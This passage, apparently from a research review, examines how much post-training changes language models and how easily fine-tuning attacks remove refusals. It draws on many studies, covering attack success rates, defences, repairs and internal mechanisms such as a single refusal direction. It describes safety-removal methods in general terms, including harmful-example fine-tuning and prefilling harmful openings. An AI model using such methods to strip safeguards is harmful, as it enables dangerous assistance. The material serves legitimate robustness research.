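- A parameter program contains a trained add-on to the weights. The usual method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, so far fewer numbers are needed than for a full update.
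- A prompt program contains instructions or examples, which it puts in front of each question.

The data and prompt programs store their text compressed with the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit. Without the model, picking a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 would take about 17 bits. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length.

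Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, and to two sizes of Olmo 3. Without any adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 545 bytes, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a photograph, raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs did not improve the score substantially. In translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

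Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle, and add-ons at the longest. The curves also help explain the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A few hundred bytes can produce most of the improvement, while the last few points may take thousands of times more, so whether adaptation looks superficial depends on the score required.

The researchers then compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The instruction-following task is IFEval, which uses easily checked requests such as "use only lowercase".

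| Model and task | Best score from the pretrained checkpoint | Program length needed for it | Length beyond which the post-trained checkpoint gains little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes | About 1 kilobyte |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes | About 1 kilobyte |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes | About 1 kilobyte |

A randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever the program. Pretraining made a good score possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

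Part of this effect may come from practice for the tests, because both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The 6.2 gigabytes is also probably more than SmolLM3 needed, because it is roughly the size of a complete fine-tuned copy of the model's weights. A program could in principle produce the same copy by storing the mathematics examples, which compress to about 4 megabytes, and repeating the training.

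### Short programs and large amounts of compute

Program length is different from training compute, because a small addition can take a lot of compute to find. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an add-on with 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes). It raised the GSM8K score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, while SFT with an equally small add-on reached only 83%. The researchers suggest that SFT has to fit every detail of its examples, relevant or not, whereas the reward in RL indicates which details matter.

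The result is less dramatic than it sounds because Alibaba had already post-trained the model, which scored 88% in a different test setup before any further training. Some of the gain may therefore have come from formatting answers correctly. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

Even so, the experiment separates the compute used in training from the size of the update, which the argument from compute tends to merge. Finding those 13 numbers took three passes through 7,500 problems with four responses to each, or 90,000 responses in total. Training all 7.6 billion weights on the same schedule uses the same number of responses and a similar order of compute, but it adjusts almost 600 million times as many numbers.

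Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers to get within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance. As with the URIAL prompt, more capable base models seem to need less added.

### From cheap to add to cheap to remove

The fact that a few kilobytes can align a model doesn't by itself imply that a few kilobytes can undo the alignment. For example, one line of code can set every weight in a model to zero, but a program that restores the model from the zeros must contain the entire model, which takes gigabytes.

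In other cases, a short program can undo the alignment. If a developer aligns a model by adding a small LoRA add-on to its weights, anyone with a copy of the add-on can subtract it. An attacker without a copy has to find another program, and a program's length doesn't measure how much work it takes to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it.

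Ordinary post-training is harder to reverse by calculation, because it changes the weights in many steps and each step depends on the one before. The 151-kilobyte program reaches a certain score starting from the pretrained weights, but it doesn't describe the changes post-training makes and may work quite differently. It also doesn't show how robust the same behaviour is in a post-trained model.

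The same short description can also produce behaviour that is easy or hard to remove, depending on where the developer puts it. Suppose a pharmacy gives its chatbot a thousand-token prompt with rules about dangerous doses. Whoever controls the prompt can easily delete the rules. If the pharmacy instead trains the model to behave the same way without the prompt, removing that behaviour requires changing the weights or finding a prompt that overrides it.

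Measuring how easily alignment can be removed requires a separate task, U, that rewards a model for complying with harmful requests. The quantity to measure is C(U_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on U given the aligned model's weights, θ. Comparing this length with the base model's would show how much harder alignment had made the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure in a related way, to judge whether releasing a model's weights makes an unsafe task easier. Removal studies already give upper limits on the length for the aligned model, since any set of examples that strips out its safety training is one such program.

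The Qwen Pilot Team's experiment shows that adding a skill can differ from removing it. The team put the RL model's tokens into the base model's solutions. It also put the base model's tokens into the RL model's solutions and counted how many it took to lower the RL model's accuracy to about the base model's.

| RL method and test | Tokens replaced to add the gain | Tokens replaced to remove it |
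|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9% of the response) | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

Removing the skill took fewer tokens than adding it in three of the four cases, but a larger share of the response in all four. Which one takes less therefore depends on whether we count tokens or their share of the response. These replacements also change only what the model writes, so we can't tell from them how much retraining it would take to remove the skill from the weights.

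Li and Liu's formula also gives no reason to expect that removing a behavior is easier than training it in. In the refund example, training raised the odds of a correction by a factor of e¹⁰. If someone then trains the resulting model with the opposite reward and the same β, the formula predicts that the odds will fall by the same factor, back to where they began. An asymmetry would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as the difference in dataset size in Ji and colleagues' theorem.

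The benchmarks also measure skills rather than values. GSM8K tests arithmetic and reasoning, and IFEval tests obedience to formatting rules. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that models are "adapted" rather than "aligned" to a task, to avoid confusion with AI safety. Showing that such skills are easy to add doesn't settle how easily values can be added, let alone removed.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring values. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on public datasets and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability that a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 would answer neutrally on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in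 the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

SFT instilled these stances quickly, but later training did not easily shift them. On the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures, preference training on a standard dataset mostly changed the probabilities by 0.2 or less. They trace this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed nearly the same values and so hardly pushed against what SFT had taught. When they built pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference training could reshape the model's stances, though the outcome varied with the algorithm. These results concern political opinions, which are not the same as honesty or refusal, but here how long a quickly learned stance lasted depended heavily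 on what the later training rewarded.

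## What removal studies show

In October 2023, two research groups reported that a small amount of further training could undo a chat model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the highest score rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten examples. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, and to about 80% with fifty or a hundred.

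Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its safeguards, so Qi and colleagues also tested harmless data. Fine-tuning for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of machine-written tasks, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second public dataset gave slightly smaller increases.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, each on 100 harmful examples, and then asked them 200 questions about kinds of harm that the examples hadn't covered. The models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of these questions before the fine-tuning and between 98.0% and 99.5% after it. The models also stayed useful. Llama 2 13B Chat's average score on six benchmarks, for example, fell only from 55.8 to 55.1.

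Many people took these results as proof that alignment is shallow, largely because removing safety training took so much less effort than adding it. Yang and colleagues put Llama 2's safety training at about 100,000 examples and undid it with 100 of their own. Qi and colleagues concluded that current methods make "relatively surface-level changes to the model". But the imbalance in effort is also hard to reconcile with the view that the amount of training determines how firmly a behaviour holds. The 100 examples contain roughly 18,000 words, so training on them took far less compute than the safety training it reversed. This later training had the advantage of coming last and directly targeting refusal.

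### Newer models

Later studies found similar results in newer models. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful examples, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Both studies tested their models on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues wrote.

| Study | Model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
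|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% |
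| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 harmless examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 100 harmless examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four open models. The method that needed the least data made Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and Mistral much less safe with 13 examples. Google's Gemma 2 withstood all four kinds of supervised fine-tuning, and only one of the two kinds of preference training removed its refusals. Some safety training therefore seems harder to remove, though the study doesn't identify what Google did differently.

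In the broadest comparison, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For each attack, they searched for the most damaging version that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They rated the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, including five with added defences. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

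OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, before releasing its weights in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI post-trained the model with RL techniques similar to those used for o3, and taught it to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave a near-final version another round of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

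Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Removing the refusals exposed the model's existing abilities, and the danger depended on how strong those were.

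An outside researcher also used a small low-rank update to make gpt-oss-20b, another, smaller reasoning model, continue text much like a base model, but this did not recover its actual base model.

### Is there a trend with the compute ratio?

None of these studies reports a compute ratio or tests a model for which the ratio is available, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Olmo 3.1 Think. OpenAI comes closest to supplying one, giving 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b's training run in a passage on pretraining, but it gives no separate figure for post-training. Removal results therefore cannot be plotted against the ratio for any set of models.

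The number of safety examples is a rough substitute, and Yang and colleagues report it for seven of their eight models. The count ranges from 70,000 for InternLM 7B to 200,000 for the two Baichuan 2 models. After the attack, InternLM gave harmful answers to 99.0% of questions, and the Baichuan models to 98.0% and 99.5%. These rates show no trend, but the attack pushed every model almost to 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found one. A weaker attack might have revealed differences.

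Hossain and colleagues' study allows a more useful comparison because it includes base models alongside their post-trained versions. Each pair shares its pretraining, but the base model has a compute ratio of zero. If post-training built resistance, the post-trained version should be less harmful after the same attack. This was generally true in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Across the malicious attacks, the post-trained 4-billion-weight model averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and its base model 0.84, and three other sizes showed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions usually ended up more harmful, though the difference was very small in the larger models.

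Part of this comes from the harmfulness score, which also reflects how good the answers are. After an attack, the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base models, but they wrote better answers when they complied. Post-training had made them more capable assistants, and after the attack they applied that ability to harmful requests. A higher ratio could therefore raise the harmfulness score without making refusals easier to remove.

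The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is probably much higher for gpt-oss-120b than for Llama 2, given the amount of RL that reasoning models receive, yet both lost almost all their refusals when attacked. This suggests that a high ratio is not enough to make refusals last, but the evidence is weak because the attacks were very different and much of gpt-oss's RL was on coding, mathematics and science. These results don't test whether a high ratio of alignment compute to pretraining compute would help.

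### Why the results are hard to compare

The result depends heavily on the further training, even for a single model. All the figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B and the same 330 harmful requests, and all the training data was harmless.

| Study | Further training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *Safety at One Shot* | School mathematics problems | 1.5% | 7.6% |
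| Zhang and colleagues, *Safety at One Shot* | Database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Safety at One Shot* | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 30.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 general instructions, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 general instructions, low-rank update | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 general instructions, low-rank update | 6.2% | 44.8% |

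With the same 100 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 75.4% when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights and 2.4% when they trained only a low-rank update. This model's alignment would therefore seem very fragile or robust depending on which method a study used, if it used only one. With 5,000 examples, the low-rank update also did serious damage, so restricting the training to a low-rank update protected the model only against the smaller attack.

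The style of the fine-tuning data matters as well as its subject. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on medical questions and answers. The model then answered 15.3% of plain harmful questions unsafely, up from 4.4%. When another model first rewrote the medical answers as structured lists with the same meaning, the share rose only to 4.5%. Fine-tuning on a dataset about Singaporean culture made the model slightly safer. Many answers in that dataset contained phrases such as "as an AI", which may have reinforced the identity the model learned in its original alignment training.

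Results also depend on how researchers test for harm. In the same study, the original medical data had a much larger effect on questions that Li and colleagues had strengthened with adversarial techniques, where unsafe answers rose from 36.7% to 95.8%. The choice of AI judge can also make a difference. On the same requests, Llama 3.1 8B started at 1.5% in one study and 6.2% in another that used a different judge. Hossain and colleagues found that the untouched Mistral 7B base model scored 0.31 for harmfulness and the post-trained version 0.64. The base model probably scored lower because it was poor at following instructions of any kind, rather than because it was safer.

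Models also differ in their type of safety training, which could hide an effect of compute or be mistaken for one. Hossain and colleagues tested several methods designed to make refusals harder to remove. One of them, TAR, lowered Llama 3 8B's worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the strength of the attack. Tuning another method, Booster, cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82 under the full attack.

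Model size is easier to rule out, at least over the range that Hossain and colleagues covered. Larger models were no harder to attack. Under the same attack, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83, while Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and the 8B version 0.81. This is weak evidence about the compute ratio, though, because model size cancels out of the ratio.

### Refusals, other behaviour and skills

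The studies show that someone who can change a model's weights can usually undo refusal with little effort. They show much less about the rest of alignment. A model that has stopped refusing may still admit when it doesn't know something, or it may also have become dishonest, and testing it only on harmful requests doesn't reveal which.

Some of what post-training teaches survives. In Yang and colleagues' study, the attacked models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, a skill they had learned in post-training, since base models are poor at it. They had learned to refuse in the same post-training, with the same compute ratio, so the ratio can't explain why only refusal disappeared. The attack's content can, because every harmful example showed the model following an instruction, which reinforced instruction-following while undoing refusal.

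Fine-tuning on harmless examples gives a fairer comparison, because it doesn't target refusal. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced refusals more than knowledge. After 100 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B lost about three-quarters of its safe responses. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its above-chance score. Qwen2.5 7B lost about a tenth of its above-chance MMLU score. This pattern fits Ji and colleagues' theorem, in which further training damages what a model learned from a small dataset faster than what it learned from a large one.

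The pattern changed with more fine-tuning. After 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model scored only 28.0% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while its ASR was 71.2%, slightly lower than after 100 examples. It had lost nearly all its measured knowledge but still responded safely to more than a quarter of the harmful requests. Some of those responses may have been safe only because the model could no longer write a useful answer, and it may have kept some knowledge that the test didn't detect. Even so, the large amount of compute behind the model's general knowledge did not keep its score from falling.

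To find out whether alignment is unusually fragile, researchers need to compare it with a skill that the model also learned late and from little data. Guo and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning models on science questions and on news articles before adding the 100 harmless examples. The science test was a poor comparison for Llama, which scored 92.6% before the science training and 90.9% after it, so it had evidently learned the subject earlier. The news test was a better comparison for Qwen, whose score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with training and fell to 37.9 after the harmless examples, so it kept about four-fifths of its gain. Llama lost its whole 1.6-point gain on the news test and another 4.8 points. Skills learned late can therefore be fragile too, but two models are too few to show whether refusal is more fragile than most.

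### The cost of restoring refusals

In several experiments, restoring alignment took less work than removing it, whereas the reverse might be expected if alignment were simply a thin layer over a harmful base model. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful examples, then fine-tuned them on a single example of a refusal, which took one or two minutes of GPU time. The attack success rate fell from 95.5% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral 7B. All three models ended up at least as safe as they had been before the harmful training. The repair worked just as well after 1,000 harmful examples.

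These models kept their scores in mathematics, database queries and summarising, so they did not reach an ASR of 0% by refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the example from 256 candidates, and a general refusal worked better than one about a particular kind of harm. On Llama 2, the attack had raised the ASR to 95.2%. A refusal about malware lowered it to 16.4%, and the best general examples lowered it to 0%.

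Guo and colleagues got similar results after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 reversed the effect of 5,000. The researchers attribute the quick recovery to safety signals that survive inside the network. They also found that starting each reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry" sharply reduced harmful answers without retraining. This is weaker evidence that the signals survive, because it would probably work on a base model too.

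Timing seems to matter here as well. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with their 100 harmful ones instead of adding them afterwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 23.0% of requests, down from 91.8% without the safe examples but well above the original model's 1.8%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one safe example at the end did more than these 100 did, though the models and examples differ too much for a strict comparison.

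Repair was less successful in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, where Zhang and colleagues restored safety only partly, and the most effective method noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general abilities. Some repairs made Gemma 2, which had resisted most attacks, less safe. The researchers also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of attack and repair. As the rounds went on, the model tended to be less unsafe after attacks and less safe after repairs than it had been in earlier rounds.

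In practice, whoever trains the model last has a large advantage. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can add safety examples after a customer's training and test the model before releasing it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues added ten safety examples, the service's minimum, to a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and brought its attack success rate from 12.4% back to 0%. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because anyone who downloads them can do the last round of training.

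## What post-training changes inside the network

In several removal studies, a handful of refusal examples repaired a model that fine-tuning had made unsafe. The small number needed suggests that the fine-tuning had left something in place for the repair to build on. Researchers can look for it directly in open models by comparing the weights and activations before and after post-training.

### The first few tokens of a reply

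Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the chat model gives each possible next token v a probability of p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence is

Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

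which is zero when the models agree. Suppose someone asks how to break into a house. The chat model gives a 98% chance to an opening that refuses, and the base model gives it 5%. Counting only two outcomes, refusing and not refusing, the divergence is about 2.8. If the models later give the same next word 90% and 88%, the divergence there is only about 0.002.

The researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests that many removal studies use. They then ran the base and chat models over each answer and measured how much their predictions diverged at every token. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later, so the chat model's predictions were much closer to the base model's once a harmful answer was under way. Lin and colleagues' earlier comparison couldn't show this because it used only text the chat model had written.

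When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal, the base models gave far fewer harmful answers.

| Base model | No set opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Post-training could therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making a few opening words more likely. The table also confirms that the "I'm sorry" openings Guo and colleagues used are weak evidence that safety survived.

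Fine-tuning attacks change the same few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions shifted most at the start of the reply.

The researchers trace this pattern to the training data. People who write example responses hardly ever write one that starts to help with a burglary and then refuses. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it isn't penalized for how it would continue one.

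*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. SFT pushes up a target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a refusal's first word has a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", the word "help" may already have a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. Nearly all the learning then happens at the opening, so training on longer refusals uses more compute but teaches the model little more.

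Different training can extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, averaged over three models. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

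*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested a Gemma 2 9B model that had received this kind of training. When made to continue from the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused in 47–61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, whereas the ordinary chat version refused in at most 1.3%. In several ordinary models, including the reasoning model gpt-oss, an opening of only 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. The large amount of RL behind gpt-oss had evidently not taught it to refuse once a harmful answer had begun, although much of that RL trained other skills.

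### One direction in the activations

At each layer, a network represents each token by a list of thousands of activations. This list defines a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and one number gives the point's position along it.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that changing a model's activations along one direction alone changes whether the model refuses. Guo and colleagues summarise this and related studies as showing that a very small number of neurons, layers and directions control safety behaviour.

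They also looked for the same concentration in the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 100 requests, they calculated the gradient g, which measures how the log-probability of a refusal changes with each weight. Averaging g gᵀ over the requests gives a matrix F, known as the Fisher information. For a small change δ in the weights, δᵀFδ is the average squared change in the log-probability of refusing. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive refusal is to a step in that direction.

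For refusal, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity over the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. By another estimate, refusal depended on about 8 directions and science on about 11. Refusal is thus more concentrated than a typical skill, but the gap is smaller than the phrase "a single direction" suggests.

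A single direction is also less surprising for refusal than it would be for alignment as a whole, because refusal is close to a yes-or-no choice, which one number can express. Computing that number may involve much more of the network. For example, a model has to detect that a question about fertiliser is really about a bomb before it can refuse, and it may do this in many different ways.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

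Researchers can test whether a model still detects harm when it no longer refuses by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and trained probes on the activations at that point. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy in chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss.

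The researchers then fine-tuned models on Alpaca, the public set of harmless tasks. Before this, the Gemma 2 model with extra training to refuse partway through refused after about 90% of harmful 100-token openings. After 50 steps, it refused after only 10%. A probe on a fine-tuned Gemma 2 still detected more than 99% of such cases after 1,000 steps, and about 90% even after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The ordinary chat model rarely refuses at this stage even before fine-tuning, so the fall from 90% to 10% concerns an unusual kind of refusal.

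A probe's success does not by itself show that safety training made a lasting change. Pretraining may have produced the signal, since a base model has to track whether a text is about poisons or baking to predict its next word. A probe may also pick up little more than vocabulary. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell human from AI writing, and simple classifiers that only counted words did as well or better.

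Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that the model itself can use the signal. When they inserted the marker after 500 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue, the ordinary Gemma 2 refused 79–94% of the time, with no probe involved. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but more than 95% of the time with the marker. The models could therefore still refuse throughout the answer, but seldom did without the marker.

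Guo and colleagues describe fine-tuning on harmless data as breaking the link between recognising harm and refusing. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and then converted the activations at each layer into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for complying now rose earlier and ended higher, so the model complied.

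The researchers next copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the reply begins. Copying them after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure, but almost any pair of models would give such a result. The only step after the final layer is a simple conversion into scores for the next token, so the copied activations already contain the safe model's preference, whichever layers produced it.

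The Fisher measurements give some independent support. After the 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusal rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, the sensitivity of refusal kept falling. Some of the rise in the last layer may reflect less certain refusals, since the gradient grows as the probability of refusing falls.

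Guo and colleagues also tested whether just a few examples cause the damage. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still raised the original Llama model's attack success rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Training on data that looks safe by this measure can evidently still disrupt refusal.

Laubrock's experiments in November 2026 suggest that post-training affects more than the layers near the output, even if refusal depends on the last layers, though they concern judgments rather than safety. In the clearest experiments, models judged whether a person or an AI had written summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock scored the answers by d′, which is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to reverse the two. SFT made two models worse at this task, and later stages of post-training changed little.

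To locate the change from post-training, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a 32-layer model to the upper layers of another version.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′, Apertus 1.5 8B | d′, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

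The early layers largely determined the result. Taking just a few of them from the SFT version was enough to impair the judgment, even when all the later layers came from the base model. This location is approximate, because the combined models sometimes scored outside the range of the two originals, and on short chat messages the effect of the early layers appeared in only one direction.

The two versions of the model differed mainly in how they used the text to answer. Probes trained on one version's activations for the text usually worked almost as well on the other version. From the middle of the network onwards, the difference was in the activations for the words after the text, where the model takes in the question and forms its answer. This resembles Guo and colleagues' account, in which a model keeps its representation of harm but no longer acts on it. However, the weights responsible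 for the difference can be much earlier in the network than the output.

Post-training can also improve how a model uses information it already represents. Several base models did poorly on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", although probes could read from their activations whether the statements were true. Post-training corrected their answers. In another experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary SFT conversations. This improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but made it order chat messages backwards.

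### Does large-scale RL change more?

Reasoning models receive much more post-training compute, so we might expect their weights to change much more. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after RL or preference training and counted the weights that stayed the same to within 0.00001.

| Model after training | Method | Weights unchanged |
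|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 86.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | RL | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | RL | 77.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |

SFT left only 6–15% of weights unchanged. The researchers attribute the difference between SFT and RL mainly to the data. In RL, a model trains on responses it was already fairly likely to write, so it needs less adjustment than when it imitates someone else's text. DPO can work similarly if the model has first had SFT on the same kind of data.

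The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen and got almost the same final models, which shows that training them mattered little to the result. Even so, 14% of the 671 billion weights in DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1-Zero, is about 94 billion.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. With steps of 0.000001, typical of RL, that takes about 80 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which these small steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026)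 tracked a 30-billion-weight Qwen model and found that fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed at each update, while more of the weights in the precise copy changed.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates a real tendency of RL to avoid the weights that matter most to the main structure of each weight matrix. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grows as RL continues. Longer RL runs may therefore alter more of the network than the published figures suggest.

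### How few numbers are enough

Training can change weights that didn't need to change to get the result, so another way to measure the size of an update is to limit what training may adjust. Morris and colleagues did this for school mathematics in the 13-number experiment. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions.

| Numbers trained | Average score | Score on AIME 2024 |
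|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% |
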